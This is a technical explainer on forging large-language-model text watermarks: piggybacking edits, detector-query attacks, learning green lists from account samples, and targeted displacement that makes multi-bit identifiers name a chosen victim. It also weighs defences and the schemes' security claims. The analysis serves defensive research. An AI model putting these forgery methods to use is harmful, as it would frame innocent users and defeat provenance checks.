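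Suppose a forger turns a harmless marked text into a malicious one. The two sets now diverge, so the detector checks for the adversarial mark. That mark would be strong if the model had written the malicious text itself. Here it is weak because the original text was harmless and carried the standard mark, and this weakness suggests forgery.

DualGuard separated maliciously rewritten texts from honest paraphrases with an average AUROC of 93%, but at a threshold that wrongly flags 5% of honest paraphrases, it caught only 26% to 78% of the malicious rewrites, depending on the model and type of text. When used to determine whether the model or a forger was responsible for malicious content, it identified 38% to 52% of the forgeries at the same false-positive rate, so neither result is strong enough to settle an individual accusation.

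The system also needs more computation and about 1.3 gigabytes of extra memory. Generating a text took 9.5 seconds, compared with 6.2 for a basic green list, and detection took 0.42 seconds instead of 0.05. Like the meaning-based marks, the system was trained with a sentiment classifier and tested on hostile rewrites, so it might miss a neutral factual change.

Cocktail, a newer design from *Tracing Provenance and Detecting Tampering with Complementary LLM Watermarks* (Feng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), detects changes in wording whether or not they change the meaning. It gives each token two marks by dividing the rounds of a SynthID-style tournament between them. The robust mark depends on one preceding token and survives light editing. The fragile mark depends on all the preceding text, so one changed word scrambles it from that point on. The detector reports the text as intact if both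 marks are strong and as tampered with if only the robust mark is strong.

At a 1% false-positive rate, Cocktail's detection rate for tampering was over 66 percentage points higher than that of the best ordinary watermark. But it can't distinguish a forger's edit from a corrected typo. Detection also depends on where the edit falls. If someone changes a word near the end, the fragile mark remains in everything before it, and the total score may still be high enough for the detector to classify the text as intact. An honest quotation of only the second half would look altered, because the text that determined its fragile mark is missing.

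### Letting the detector choose the words

Someone who can query the detector can forge a mark without any genuine marked text. In the version Pang and colleagues tested, the forger writes with an ordinary local model. At each step, the forger submits the text to the detector with each of the model's three most likely tokens added in turn, and keeps the token that scores highest.

If half the vocabulary is green, at least one of three candidates will be green 87.5% of the time (1 − 0.5³). A 200-token text could then have about 175 green tokens, well above the 129 needed for a z-score above 4. A longer context doesn't help the provider, because the detector computes the right green list for each query.

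With Llama-2-7B as the local model, 98% of the forgeries passed detection under both the basic green list and Unigram. Under the distortion-free scheme by Kuditipudi and others, 85% passed, at a lenient false-positive rate of 5%. Each token took about three queries, so a 200-token forgery would take around 600.

This attack relies on seeing the exact score. A detector that answers only yes or no reveals much less, since changing one token rarely changes the verdict. Pang and colleagues propose a defence that still reports a score but adds random noise to it. They scale the noise to the largest change that replacing one token can cause:

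Δ = (h + 1) / √(γ(1 − γ)l)

With a one-token context, γ = 0.5 and 200 tokens, Δ is 0.28. If the noise is typically four times as large, the forger can't tell whether a small rise in the score came from a better token or from the noise. The detector computes the noise from the submitted text and a secret key, so the same text always gets the same noise, and the forger can't average it out by resubmitting the text.

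On the basic green list, this defence reduced successful forgeries from 98% to zero and lowered the detector's accuracy from 98.2% to 97.2%. Across the other watermarks and models, it reduced the forgery success rate to about 20% or less. A forger could still change several tokens at once to produce a larger difference, but would need many more queries. The researchers therefore also recommend limiting queries and checking users' identities. Noise doesn't protect against piggybacking, which doesn't use the detector.

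Anthropic offers its text detector only as a private preview. Eligible organisations include regulators, law enforcement, media, fact-checkers, independent researchers, educational organisations and EU civil society groups. Selected companies can also use it to check their own Claude output. Restricting access prevents most forgers from using the detector, although someone inside an approved organisation could misuse it.

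Anthropic plans to widen access, and Puccetti suggests a public service that would pass any submitted text to the participating providers' detectors. Such a service would help people check suspicious texts, but it would also give forgers the access they need unless it withheld exact scores or added noise.

### When the altered text names a user

Piggybacking also works on multi-bit watermarks. The altered text keeps most of its original votes, so the decoder still tends to return the identifier of the account that generated it. Suppose a 208-token text carries a 16-bit message under the binary form of MPAC, with 13 votes for each bit, and 80% of the votes are correct. If errors are independent, the decoder recovers all 16 bits about 89% of the time. With a one-token context, ten scattered edits make 20 votes random. This lowers the share of correct votes to 77%, and the decoder still recovers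 the whole message about 79% of the time.

A longer message leaves fewer votes for each bit, so the same edits would damage the identifier more often. But honest edits would damage it too, and if the provider makes the message more robust to them, the identifier would also be more likely to survive a forger's edits.

The message changes who takes the blame. With a zero-bit mark, a forger can alter text from their own account and embarrass the provider anonymously, but a multi-bit mark would lead back to the forger. To frame someone else, the forger needs a marked text that this person generated, such as an email or a blog post. The forger can then alter it without knowing the victim's identifier or having an account. The text already carries an exact match to that identifier, which is normally the hardest result to forge.

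Pang and colleagues tested only zero-bit marks, so this conclusion is inferred from how the decoder works, without a measured success rate to support it. *StealthInk* (2025), which presents a multi-bit watermark, argues that such marks are harder to spoof because they are more complex. That argument applies to forgers who have to learn which tokens the watermark favors, which a piggybacking forger doesn't need to do.

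## What changes for a forger when the watermark carries a message

A forger who learns from samples has to work out which tokens the watermark favours, and some researchers expect a message to make this much harder. Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Majority Bit-Aware Watermarking for Large Language Models*, leave forgery out of their tests for two reasons. Citing *StealthInk*, they argue that a multi-bit mark spreads varied signals across the tokens, which makes successful forgery far more complicated. They also argue that spoofing becomes ineffective when the watermark's hash function behaves like a random oracle, an idealised function used in cryptographic proofs, and cite *Provably Robust Multi-bit Watermarking for AI-generated Text* (Qu, Zheng and colleagues, 2025).

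*StealthInk* bases its claim on the direction of the watermark's push. When each token carries one bit of a message, the direction varies along the text because some tokens carry a 0 and others a 1. But a zero-bit green list also changes with the context, and forgers have still learned such lists because the same context always produces the same push. Whether a message prevents this learning depends on whose text the forger collects.

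### How RSBH works and what its security argument covers

Qu and colleagues designed their scheme, which Xu and colleagues call RSBH, to fix a weakness in MPAC. In MPAC, the preceding text determines which bit of the message a token votes on, so common words give some bits too many votes. "The" makes up 3.4% of a large collection of web text, while each bit of a 32-bit message would get about 3.1% of the votes if they were spread evenly. In an illustration with 16 bits and 200 tokens, one bit gets 3 votes and another gets 23.

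RSBH groups the bits into segments and embeds each segment as a unit:

1. The software cuts the message into k segments of a few bits each. A Reed–Solomon code, a standard method of error correction, turns these into n segments, where n is larger than k. The decoder can then recover the message as long as no more than (n − k)/2 segments are wrong. With four original segments and six embedded ones, it can correct one.
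2. For each new token, the preceding token selects a segment. A secret table makes this assignment and balances it, so that each segment gets about the same share of ordinary text.
3. The key, the preceding token and the value of the selected segment together determine a green list containing half the vocabulary. The software boosts those tokens as usual.

The decoder tries every possible value for each segment, keeps the one that makes the most tokens green, and then applies the error correction. For a 20-bit message in 200 tokens, Qu and colleagues recovered the whole message from 97.6% of texts, compared with 49.2% for MPAC. After a copy-paste attack, which mixes in other text, the rates were 90% and 32%. The same error correction would also repair some of a forger's mistakes.

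The security analysis treats the hash function as a random oracle, which gives a random answer to each new input and the same answer whenever an input is repeated. Qu and colleagues assume a stronger attacker than a real one, who can choose inputs, see the hash outputs directly and then test up to Q candidate keys. They show that this improves the attacker's chance of finding the key, compared with blind guessing, by at most Q/2ⁿ, where n is now the length of the hash output in bits. With 128-bit outputs, a billion billion guesses would add less than 1 in 10²⁰ to that chance.

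This bound protects the key, but the stealing attacks never recover it. They rely on a random oracle always giving the same answer to the same input. In RSBH, the inputs are the key, one preceding token and one segment value. If the forger learns from a single account, the segment values stay fixed, so each preceding token always leads to the same green list. The forger then has no more lists to learn than under a zero-bit green-list watermark with a one-token context, which Carmona and colleagues forged at least 90% of the time.

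The random-oracle argument applies even less well to MajorMark, the scheme that Xu and colleagues propose. MajorMark divides the vocabulary into as many groups as the message has bits, and favours the groups whose bits match the more common value in the message. For the message 110111, it favours the five groups that stand for a 1. The published implementation computes its seed by multiplying the key by the numbers of the two preceding tokens and adding a small term for the majority bit. "Old river" and "river old" therefore give the same seed, whereas a random oracle would give them unrelated seeds.

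Xu and colleagues also argue that MajorMark offers no fixed target for stealing, because the groups change with the context and random messages favour no group over another. The point about random messages holds for text collected from many accounts. But one account's message doesn't change, so in that account's text the watermark always favours the same words after the same two tokens.

### Learning from a single account

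MPAC is simple enough to show what a message changes. In the earlier example, the watermark for the account with the message 1011 always makes "rose" and "froze" more likely after "river".

A forger who counts the words that follow "river" in this account's text sees the same pattern that a zero-bit green list containing half the vocabulary would produce. The number of lists to learn is the same whether the message has 1 bit or 64. The forger doesn't need to know the message, the positions or even that the mark carries a message. Counting and fine-tuning therefore work as before. Sander and colleagues recovered the message from the output of student models, which shows that it carries over too.

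The forgery will then identify the account it came from, as a piggybacked text does. If that is the forger's own account, the text still looks like the provider's work to anyone who only checks for a mark, but the provider can look up the customer and will probably find thousands of queries made to collect samples. This deters customers who can be identified, but it matters much less to someone who opened the account with a false name and a stolen card.

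The samples can also come from someone else's account. Suppose a shop runs its customer-service chatbot on a watermarked model and uses one account for all its conversations. Anyone can question the chatbot, and every answer carries the shop's identifier. A forger who learns from enough answers could write text that carries the same identifier, without having an account or knowing what the identifier is. Private individuals are safer from this, because few publish the thousands of answers that most stealing attacks need.

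### Learning from many accounts

Text pooled from many accounts is where the varied signals do help. Suppose the accounts have random messages. At any context, half of them boost one half of the vocabulary and the rest boost the other half. Let p be a token's original probability, and let a be the total original probability of all the tokens in its half. The watermark changes p to

p · e^δ / (a · e^δ + 1 − a) when the account's bit favours the token's half, and

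p / (a + (1 − a) · e^δ) when it favours the other half.

If both halves hold equal probability, a is 0.5 and the average of the two values is exactly p, so the preferences cancel and the forger sees ordinary text. If the halves are unequal, some of the watermark's effect remains. The table shows the factor by which the watermark multiplies the token's probability when δ = 2.

| Probability held by the token's half | Account favours this half | Account favours the other half | Average over random messages |
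|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 2.85 | 0.17 | 1.51 |
| 50% | 1.76 | 0.24 | 1.00 |
| 75% | 1.28 | 0.38 | 0.83 |

In pooled MPAC text, the less likely half of the vocabulary therefore looks favoured. With enough data, a forger could use this to find the split at contexts where one half is much more likely than the other. But the split doesn't reveal which half stands for a 1, and the assignment changes unpredictably from context to context. Text that imitated the pattern would produce votes for 0 and 1 more or less at random, so the decoder would find no consistent message.

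Under a zero-bit watermark, every account favours the same tokens. A green token therefore keeps the factor in the second column however many accounts contribute, and text scraped from thousands of strangers is as useful to a forger as text from one. The forger can then collect samples from public websites without querying the model. Under MPAC, random messages largely remove this option.

The cancellation is incomplete when only a few accounts contribute. Suppose a forger mixes equal amounts of text from accounts with the messages 1011, 1100 and 0110. At each position, two of the three accounts agree, and with equal halves the tokens they favour are still 25% more common than in ordinary text. A forger who learned these preferences well would produce text that decodes to the majority at each position, 1110, which belongs to none of the three accounts. The text would still appear to come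 from the provider, but its message would no longer identify the forger's accounts.

RSBH also leaves more of a trace in pooled text than MPAC does. With 4-bit segments, each preceding token has 16 possible green lists, and the account determines which one is used. A token is on eight of these lists on average, but by chance about 4% of tokens are on 12 or more. If green tokens hold half the probability before a boost of δ = 2, a token on 12 lists is 38% more common in pooled text than in unmarked text. Writing mainly such tokens would raise the green count for most of the 16 segment values. No particular message would stand out, but a test that only checked for a high green count could accept the text as marked.

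### Fewer votes for each bit

Longer messages are also harder to recover, because under MPAC, T tokens give each of L bits only about T/L votes. Suppose 75% of the tokens in a genuine 200-token text fall in the favoured half. With an 8-bit message, each bit gets 25 votes and the majority is right 99.7% of the time, so all eight bits are right about 97% of the time. With a 32-bit message, each bit gets about six votes and is right only 90% of the time, so the whole message is right about 3% of the time.

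The calculation is the same for a forger who also puts 75% of the tokens in the right half. But a forger who knows only some of the lists may put fewer tokens there, and a long message then reduces the forger's chance of success much more. The table compares a genuine text at 75% with a forgery at 65%. It assumes that the votes spread evenly and that each token is right or wrong independently. The detection test adds up the winning votes, as MPAC does, with a false-positive rate of 1 in 1,000. The detection figures are approximate.

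| Message | Votes per bit | Genuine text detected | Forgery detected | Genuine message fully right | Forged message fully right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (zero-bit) | All pooled | 100% | 90% | – | – |
| 8 bits | 25 | 100% | 60% | 97% | 61% |
| 16 bits | 12 | 99% | 35% | 57% | 8% |
| 32 bits | 6 | 90% | 15% | 3% | 0.02% |

Adding bits therefore makes forgery harder under MPAC when the forged mark is weaker than the genuine one. Even when the forger only wants the text to test positive, the success rate drops from about 90% to 15%. The drawback for the provider is that the decoder can hardly ever read a 32-bit identifier from a genuine text of this length.

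The forger can also compensate by boosting the learned tokens more strongly, which raises the share of tokens in the correct half. DITTO's forgeries were sometimes more detectable than genuine marked text. The forger can also write more. A forgery at 65% needs to be only about three times as long as a genuine text at 75% for its message to be recovered equally reliably. The forger chooses the length and strength of the forgery, while the provider has to keep its model's prose readable and mark short answers too.

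Many papers report bit accuracy, the share of bits that the decoder gets right, which can be high even when the whole message is often wrong. In tests by Xu and colleagues with 500 tokens, MPAC's bit accuracy was 99.4% for 8-bit messages and 89.2% for 32-bit ones. If the errors were independent, the whole message would be correct about 95% and 3% of the time, respectively. For MajorMark, they measured both rates and found a bit accuracy of 96.9% but a fully correct message in only 26% of the detected texts.

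Other decoders recover more of the message from the same text. *Look It Up* (2026) describes a scheme that gives each possible message a long codeword that differs from every other codeword in many places. The decoder compares the text with every codeword and returns the closest one. In most settings, it recovered 24-bit messages at a very high rate from texts as short as 127 tokens. The steep drop under MPAC therefore comes partly from deciding each bit separately.

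Even an ideal decoder of this kind would work better for the party with the stronger mark. Suppose each message has its own random pattern of favoured halves over 200 tokens. To be read correctly, the right message has to match more tokens than any wrong one. By chance, the best wrong message will match about 120 tokens if there are 256 possible messages (8 bits) and about 144 if there are 4.3 billion (32 bits). A genuine text with 75% of its tokens in the favoured halves matches 150 on average, so the decoder would read a 32-bit message correctly about 80% of the time. A forgery at 65% matches 130 on average, and would succeed about 90% of the time with 8 bits but only about 2% with 32. A forger at 75% would again do as well as the provider.

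### Who gets the blame when the message is wrong

A forgery that fails to reproduce its intended message may still carry one that belongs to a customer. With a million accounts, a random 32-bit message belongs to a customer only once in about 4,300 tries. A 20-bit message has just 1,048,576 possible values, so a random one belongs to a customer 95% of the time.

The provider can easily dismiss a decoded message only if it belongs to no customer. This is also a problem for honest text, which can decode to the wrong message. Qu and colleagues found that MPAC recovered only 49.2% of 20-bit messages from 200-token texts. If a provider with a million accounts accepted every decoded message, it would attribute about 48% of genuine texts to the wrong customer.

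A longer MPAC message leaves room for more unused values, but it is harder to read unless the text is also longer. Sparse identifiers also don't protect against a forger who has learned one account's preferences well, because that forger is copying a message that is in use.

The provider can reject some garbled messages by first testing whether the text carries a mark at all. That test has to be reliable, because an error-correcting decoder looks for the nearest valid message and can find one in ordinary text too. *Block-wise Codeword Embedding for Reliable Multi-bit Text Watermarking* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) reports that, with 10% of the words replaced by synonyms, its reproduction of RSBH wrongly accepted more than 90% of unmarked texts and its reproduction of MPAC about half. Under such a detector, someone could "forge" a mark by submitting almost any text.

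Their own scheme, BREW, repeats the message in separate blocks. The decoder takes the most common reading as its estimate of the message, then counts the blocks that match the exact codeword for that message. Under the same synonym replacement, it accepted 96.5% of marked texts and 2% of unmarked ones.

BREW might be easy to forge, however. It splits the vocabulary according to the key and the block number, and ignores the preceding words. For an account with a fixed message, the favoured half at the 50th token would therefore be the same in every answer. A forger could count which tokens appear at each position, and a typical text has only a few hundred positions to learn. The splits repeat from one text to the next, which weakens Kim and colleagues' argument that changing the split from block to block keeps attackers from working it out. Gu and colleagues' student models learned another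 watermark that depended on position in this way. How a scheme uses the preceding words can thus matter more to a forger than how many bits it embeds.

### How StealthInk hides its preferences

*StealthInk* proposes a multi-bit watermark that preserves the token probabilities on average, and compares how easily a forger can imitate this watermark, MPAC and RSBH. Like MPAC, the watermark assigns each token to one position in the message. It then rules out some candidate tokens and doubles the probability of others.

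Suppose the vocabulary has only four tokens. The key and the three preceding tokens put them in the order "rose", "fell", "froze", "flooded", with probabilities of 30%, 10%, 40% and 20%. Laid end to end, these probabilities fill a line from 0 to 1, and the first two cover the part from 0 to 0.4.

If the bit is 0, the software removes the first half of the vocabulary, which covers the stretch from 0 to 0.4. It doubles the mirror image of that stretch, from 0.6 to 1, which contains half the probability of "froze" and all the probability of "flooded". The part in between stays the same. If the bit is 1, the same rule would remove the second half of the vocabulary, from 0.4 to 1, and double its mirror image, from 0 to 0.6. Because these stretches overlap between 0.4 and 0.6, the software leaves that part unchanged, removes the stretch from 0.6 to 1 and doubles the stretch from 0 to 0.4.

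| Token | Original probability | With bit 0 | With bit 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| rose | 30% | 0% | 60% |
| fell | 10% | 0% | 20% |
| froze | 40% | 60% | 20% |
| flooded | 20% | 40% | 0% |

The decoder recomputes the order and, for each bit value, counts the tokens in the half that value would have removed. It chooses the value with the smaller count.

The last two columns average to the original probability. With one bit per position, this is true for every token and every order, so text pooled over random bits shows no preference. With MPAC, it is true only when the two halves have equal probability. But if the bit is fixed, "rose" either disappears after this context or becomes twice as likely, so the preference is very visible.

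The researchers therefore include the time of each request, to the millisecond, along with the user's identifier, so that the message changes even within one account. They place the fastest-changing bits in the first few tokens and spread the rest of the message over the remaining text. They argue that a forger comparing marked and unmarked probabilities would have to send the same prompt from the same account perhaps 100,000 times within a second or less.

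This protects the tokens that carry the time, but the bits of the user's identifier stay the same in every answer from that account. When a context assigned to one of those bits recurs, the watermark removes the same half of the vocabulary, whatever the time or prompt. A forger could collect these repetitions over weeks. Each context is three preceding tokens, so there are many to learn and the attack would need a lot of text, but it wouldn't need simultaneous queries.

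### What StealthInk's forgery test found

The experiment follows the stealing attack by Jovanović and colleagues. The researchers collected answers to 30,000 news prompts from a watermarked Llama 2 7B. They then used Mistral 7B to forge 100 texts for creative-writing prompts from the Dolly collection and 100 for book reports, each under 800 tokens. They repeated this for messages of one bit and two bits. The table shows the share of forgeries that the detector accepted at two thresholds.

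| Watermark | Bits | Dolly, 10% false positives | Dolly, p ≤ 0.001 | Book reports, 10% false positives | Book reports, p ≤ 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MPAC | 1 | 60% | 70% | 73% | 69% |
| MPAC | 2 | 83% | 83% | 84% | 71% |
| RSBH | 1 | 97% | 99% | 93% | 100% |
| RSBH | 2 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| StealthInk | 1 | 29% | 45% | 50% | 33% |
| StealthInk | 2 | 57% | 67% | 65% | 54% |

The researchers define the stricter threshold as a p-value of at most 0.001, which limits false positives. The original table labels it as a false-negative rate of 1 in 1,000, but this is probably a mistake, because a false-negative rate that low would mean accepting almost every marked text.

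The detector accepted 60% of the one-bit MPAC forgeries for Dolly at the lenient threshold and 70% at the strict one, although a stricter threshold can't accept more of the same texts. The researchers discarded forgeries that GPT-4 rated below 6.5 out of 10, and may have done so for only one of the two measures. The rates are therefore rough, but the forger clearly succeeded often against MPAC and almost always against RSBH.

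This undermines Xu and colleagues' case for ignoring forgery. They cite *StealthInk* as showing that multi-bit marks are hard to forge, and Qu and colleagues as proving that spoofing is ineffective. But in the *StealthInk* experiment, the detector accepted at least 93% of the RSBH forgeries in every test.

The comparison between the three schemes doesn't isolate the effect of preserving probabilities. Following the original papers, the researchers used a boost of δ = 2 for MPAC and δ = 6 for RSBH. A boost of 2 multiplies the weight of green tokens by 7.4, while a boost of 6 multiplies it by about 400 and makes the preferences much easier to learn. RSBH's lists also depend on one preceding token and StealthInk's on three, and longer contexts have made forgery harder in zero-bit tests as well.

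StealthInk's mark is also weaker to begin with, and a mark that the provider struggles to read is harder to forge convincingly. With 24 bits in 200 tokens, the detector caught 85% of genuine StealthInk texts at a 1% false-positive rate, compared with 98.5% for MPAC. Its bit accuracy was 87%, so it would recover the whole message only about 4% of the time if errors were independent. In later tests by Xu and colleagues on the model Qwen3-8B, with 32-bit messages, StealthInk's bit accuracy was 49%, no better than guessing.

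### Why one and two bits can't settle the question

Most forgery success rates rose when the message grew from one bit to two. For Dolly prompts at the lenient threshold, success went from 60% to 83% for MPAC and from 29% to 57% for StealthInk. These results don't support the claim that extra bits make forgery harder. They are only weak evidence that extra bits help the forger, because the rise may come from the particular word lists that the key produced.

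Such short messages also barely test how a message could hinder a forger. In a 400-token text, each bit of a two-bit message gets about 200 votes, so the forger can make many mistakes without losing a bit. Each bit of a 32-bit message would get about 12. The experiment also measured only whether the detector accepted a text as marked. Even a random guess would match a one-bit message half the time, whereas a provider with a million customers needs at least 20 bits to tell them apart.

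The result also depends on whether the message stayed the same while the forger collected samples. If it did, the one-bit and two-bit versions of MPAC both behaved like a fixed green list, so the second bit should have made little difference. If the messages were random, most of MPAC's preferences should have cancelled out, and the forger's success would be hard to explain. The high success rates against MPAC therefore suggest a fixed message, the case in which the number of bits least affects what a forger has to learn.

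A test of how forgery scales with message length would increase the message from 1 bit to 32 while keeping the text length, context and boost the same. It would compare samples from one account with samples from many, and count exact matches as well as positive detections. According to the derivations above, a forger with one account should learn the preferences equally well at every message length, while a forger with pooled text should learn little from MPAC even at one bit. Exact matches should become rarer as the message grows. How much faster they do so for forged text than for genuine text should depend on how strong the forger can make the mark.

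## Making the watermark name a chosen user

A forger who imitates or edits marked text reproduces whatever identifier that text carries, so to frame a particular customer, the forger needs text from that customer's account. Targeted displacement, an attack that Batorski and colleagues published in October 2026, removes this requirement. The forger can rewrite a text from their own account so that its watermark names someone whose writing they have never seen. Researchers had already warned that this might be possible, but Batorski and colleagues know of no earlier attack that does it.

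To carry out the attack, a forger needs the base model, the victim's identifier, and the probability of every possible next token for one or more accounts whose identifiers the forger knows. The forger does not need the key or the decoder.

### Reading an account's green list

If the forger divides an account's token probabilities under MPAC by the base model's, the ratio is e^δ/Z for every favoured token and 1/Z for every other token.

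Take the earlier example of an account with the message 1011, where the key and the word "river" select position 2 and the watermark favours "rose" and "froze". With δ = 2 and made-up base probabilities, the forger would see this:

| Next token after "river" | Base model | Account 1011 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| rose | 30% | 52.9% | 1.76 |
| froze | 20% | 35.2% | 1.76 |
| flooded | 35% | 8.3% | 0.24 |
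| fell | 15% | 3.6% | 0.24 |

A forger who sees the probabilities once learns the whole list, including rare words that a forger who counts samples would almost never see. The probabilities don't show which position of the message the key selected, or whether "rose" and "froze" stand for a 0 or a 1.

### Comparing accounts

In any given context, two accounts have identical green lists if their identifiers have the same bit at the hidden position, and opposite lists otherwise. The forger knows both identifiers, so they can narrow down the position by checking whether the lists match.

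Batorski and colleagues illustrate this with a 4-bit message and two accounts. The messages below are chosen to fit their example.

| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Account A | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Account B | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Victim | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

After "river", A and B have opposite lists, so the hidden position must be 1 or 2. The victim's bits match A's at both positions, so the victim has A's list, and the forger should write "rose" or "froze". After "rose", A and B have the same list, so the hidden position must be 3 or 4. The victim's bits differ from A's at both positions, so the forger should choose from the half of the vocabulary that A does not favour.

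The forger does not need to know whether the position is 3 or 4. Neither account needs to have a 0 there, because the forger can see the half that both accounts avoid as easily as the half they favour.

Batorski and colleagues call positions 3 and 4 twins because no comparison of these accounts can separate them. Positions 1 and 2 are also twins. Within each group of twins, the forger can either keep all of A's bits or flip them all. The two groups therefore allow four messages: 1011, 0111, 1000 and 0100. With only one account, all the positions are twins, so the forger can reach only that account's message and its complement, in which every bit is flipped.

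### Steering the paraphrase

To produce the forged text, the forger asks an ordinary chat model to paraphrase the passage and preserve every fact. Before the model chooses each token, the forger's software computes the victim's green list for that context and rules out every token that isn't on it. The model tends to get stuck in loops under this constraint, so the software also blocks repeated sequences of four tokens.

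When all the tokens on the victim's list are very unlikely, the software can boost them instead of excluding every other token. This produces better text, but some tokens can then count toward the wrong bit.

Under the strict rule, almost every vote supports the victim's identifier. A provider can't apply that rule to its own model without ruining the prose, so it only makes the favoured tokens more likely. The forged mark is therefore usually stronger than a genuine one, and a long message hurts the provider more than the forger.

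### Messages that stay out of reach

Suppose instead that the victim's identifier is 1010, which matches A at position 3 but not at position 4. When A and B have the same list, the forger can't tell whether the key has selected position 3, which requires that list, or position 4, which requires the opposite one.

More queries won't help the forger. Another key could be identical except that it swaps positions 3 and 4. Each account has the same bit at both positions, so its text would be watermarked the same way under either key. But a text that decodes to 1010 under one key decodes to 1001 under the other. The two keys are equally likely, so the forger can't succeed more than half the time.

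Batorski and colleagues prove the general version of this limit:

chance of success ≤ 1 / ∏ C(|T|, a_T)

The product runs over the groups of twins. For each group T, |T| is the number of positions in it, a_T is the number of these where the victim's message differs from account A's, and C(|T|, a_T) is the number of ways to choose a_T positions out of |T|. For the victim 1010, the groups contribute C(2, 0) = 1 and C(2, 1) = 2, so the limit is 1 / (1 · 2), or 50%. For 0010, which differs from A's message at one position in each group, the limit is 1 / (2 · 2), or 25%.

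The limit applies to any attack, including one that adapts its queries to earlier answers. It assumes that the key assigns positions and halves independently at random for each context, and that the forger learns about the key only through their own accounts. The decoder must also treat ties evenly. If it turned every tie into a 1, an empty text would always decode to all 1s, whatever the key. A forger could then beat the limit against the user whose message is all 1s, although an empty text is unlikely to incriminate that user.

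### How the number of accounts grows with the message

Extra bits protect customers extremely well against a forger with a single account. If the victim's identifier differs from the forger's in half its bits, the limit is 1 in 70 for an 8-bit message and 1 in about 600 million for a 32-bit one. But a forger can open more accounts, and the number needed grows slowly as the message gets longer.

Batorski and colleagues don't give a formula for the number of accounts a forger needs, but a lower bound follows from their definition of twins. With n accounts, each position has a string of n − 1 yes-or-no answers, one for whether each other account has the same bit there as account A. Two positions are twins if their strings are the same. There are 2^(n−1) possible strings, so L positions can all have different strings only if 2^(n−1) ≥ L. The forger therefore needs at least 1 + log₂L accounts.

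This minimum assumes ideally chosen identifiers, and a forger normally has to accept whatever the provider assigns. If identifiers are random, any two positions have the same string with probability 1/2^(n−1). There are C(L, 2) = L(L − 1)/2 pairs of positions, so n accounts separate all of them with a probability of at least

1 − C(L, 2) / 2^(n−1)

| Message | Possible identifiers | Limit with one account, if half the bits differ | Fewest accounts that can separate all positions | Random accounts for a 95% chance |
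|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 bits | 256 | 1 in 70 | 4 | 11 |
| 16 bits | 65,536 | 1 in 12,870 | 5 | 13 |
| 32 bits | 4.3 billion | 1 in 600 million | 6 | 15 |
| 64 bits | 1.8 × 10¹⁹ | 1 in 1.8 × 10¹⁸ | 7 | 17 |

The forger therefore needs only about two more accounts when the message doubles in length. Once all the positions are separate, the forger can forge any identifier, so 15 accounts could be enough to frame any of 4.3 billion customers.

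Real identifiers may not be random. If a provider numbers its accounts in order, a dozen accounts that a forger opens on the same day will probably share all but their last few bits. The forger can then name only customers whose identifiers match at all the shared positions. That rules out most customers, but not those who signed up at about the same time.

### Checking a forgery without the decoder

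A forger who uses targeted displacement can estimate a forgery's chance of success before releasing it, which a forger who learns from samples cannot do. Batorski and colleagues call this estimate a certificate.

For each distinct pair of a context and the token that follows it, the forger knows whether the token is on the victim's list, and so whether it votes for or against the victim's bit. The forger also knows which group of twins contains the hidden position. Software assigns each context a random position from its group, adds up the votes and checks whether the victim's bit wins at every position. It repeats this 1,000 times for MPAC, and the certificate is the share of draws in which the victim's bit wins at every position. If the forger couldn't work out the victim's list for a context, the software counts the token there as a vote against, which keeps the estimate cautious.

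Suppose a forger has one account with a 4-bit message, wants the forged text to carry the complement of that message, and uses only tokens on the victim's list. Every vote then supports the victim's message, so the decoder needs just one vote at each position. The chance that all four positions receive a vote is 23% with five distinct contexts and 99% with 20.

The researchers prove that, under the same ideal-key assumption, the certificate is a lower bound on the real chance of success. They checked it on between 9,200 and 12,900 rewrites for each of four schemes and two writing rules. The decoder returned the victim's identifier every time the certificate was 100%, and at most 5% of the time when it was zero. Intermediate values were less reliable for XMark, where the average certificate was too high in 13 of 108 test conditions, but a forger can discard any rewrite with a certificate below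 100%.

### Results on MPAC

The main tests used marked, news-style, 200-token texts from Llama-2-7B, Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3.5-4B and Qwen3.5-9B, with 100 texts for each model and message length. The forger had eight accounts for 8-bit messages and 12 for 16-bit ones, and the victim's identifier was random. The decoder returned the victim's exact identifier for 100% of the 8-bit rewrites and 96% to 99% of the 16-bit ones. When the forger had only one account and the target was the complement of its identifier, the rates were 100% for 8-bit messages and 96% to 100% for 16-bit ones. After an ordinary paraphrase, about half the bits matched, as expected by chance.

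The decoder did worse on genuine text. It read 93.5% to 95.8% of the bits correctly in the original texts carrying 16-bit identifiers. If errors were independent, it would recover the whole identifier only 34% to 50% of the time. Under these conditions, it would identify the forger's chosen victim more reliably than it would identify the true author.

With 32-bit messages, the forger's success fell to 65% because the texts were too short, not because there were too few accounts to separate the positions. The preceding token alone determines the position, and common words recur, so a short text can leave some positions without a vote. If a 200-token rewrite contains 130 different preceding tokens and all their votes are correct, the chance that every position receives at least one vote is 99.6% with 16 positions but only about 60% with 32, close to the measured rate. Doubling the texts to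 400 tokens raised success to 87%.

Even longer messages wouldn't help a provider, because the decoder would fail on the provider's own texts before it failed on forgeries. With 64-bit messages in 400-token texts, the decoder recovered no genuine identifier in full under any of the schemes tested at that length. It still returned the forger's chosen identifier about 20% of the time for MPAC and 82% to 85% for XMark.

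### Why one account breaks Cycle-Shift

How many accounts the forger needs depends on what one account's green lists reveal about another's. Under Cycle-Shift, they reveal everything.

*Three Bricks to Consolidate Watermarks for Large Language Models* (Fernandez, Chaffin and colleagues, 2023) proposed this scheme, which uses one secret pattern per context and rotates it by the number that the message represents. In a simulation with up to 10,000 possible users and nobody trying to mislead the decoder, the green-list version traced 55% of marked texts to the right user and none to the wrong user, at a false-positive rate of one in a million.

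The rotation lets a forger make the watermark name a chosen user. Suppose the vocabulary has eight tokens, numbered 0 to 7, with counting past 7 starting again at 0, and a secret pattern selects 0 and 3. An account with message 2 favours the tokens that land on the pattern when 2 is added to their number, which are 6 and 1. The forger sees the list {1, 6}, knows that the message is 2, and adds 2 to each number to recover the pattern {0, 3}. Subtracting 5 from each number in the pattern then gives {3, 6}, the list for a victim with message 5. This calculation does not depend on the length of the message.

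The forger can see only part of the pattern when there are more possible messages than tokens in the vocabulary, as with 16-bit messages on Llama-2-7B. Trying all 4.3 billion rotations would be impractical for 32-bit messages, so Batorski and colleagues tested a variant with four separate 8-bit blocks. This variant was also vulnerable to a forger with a single account.

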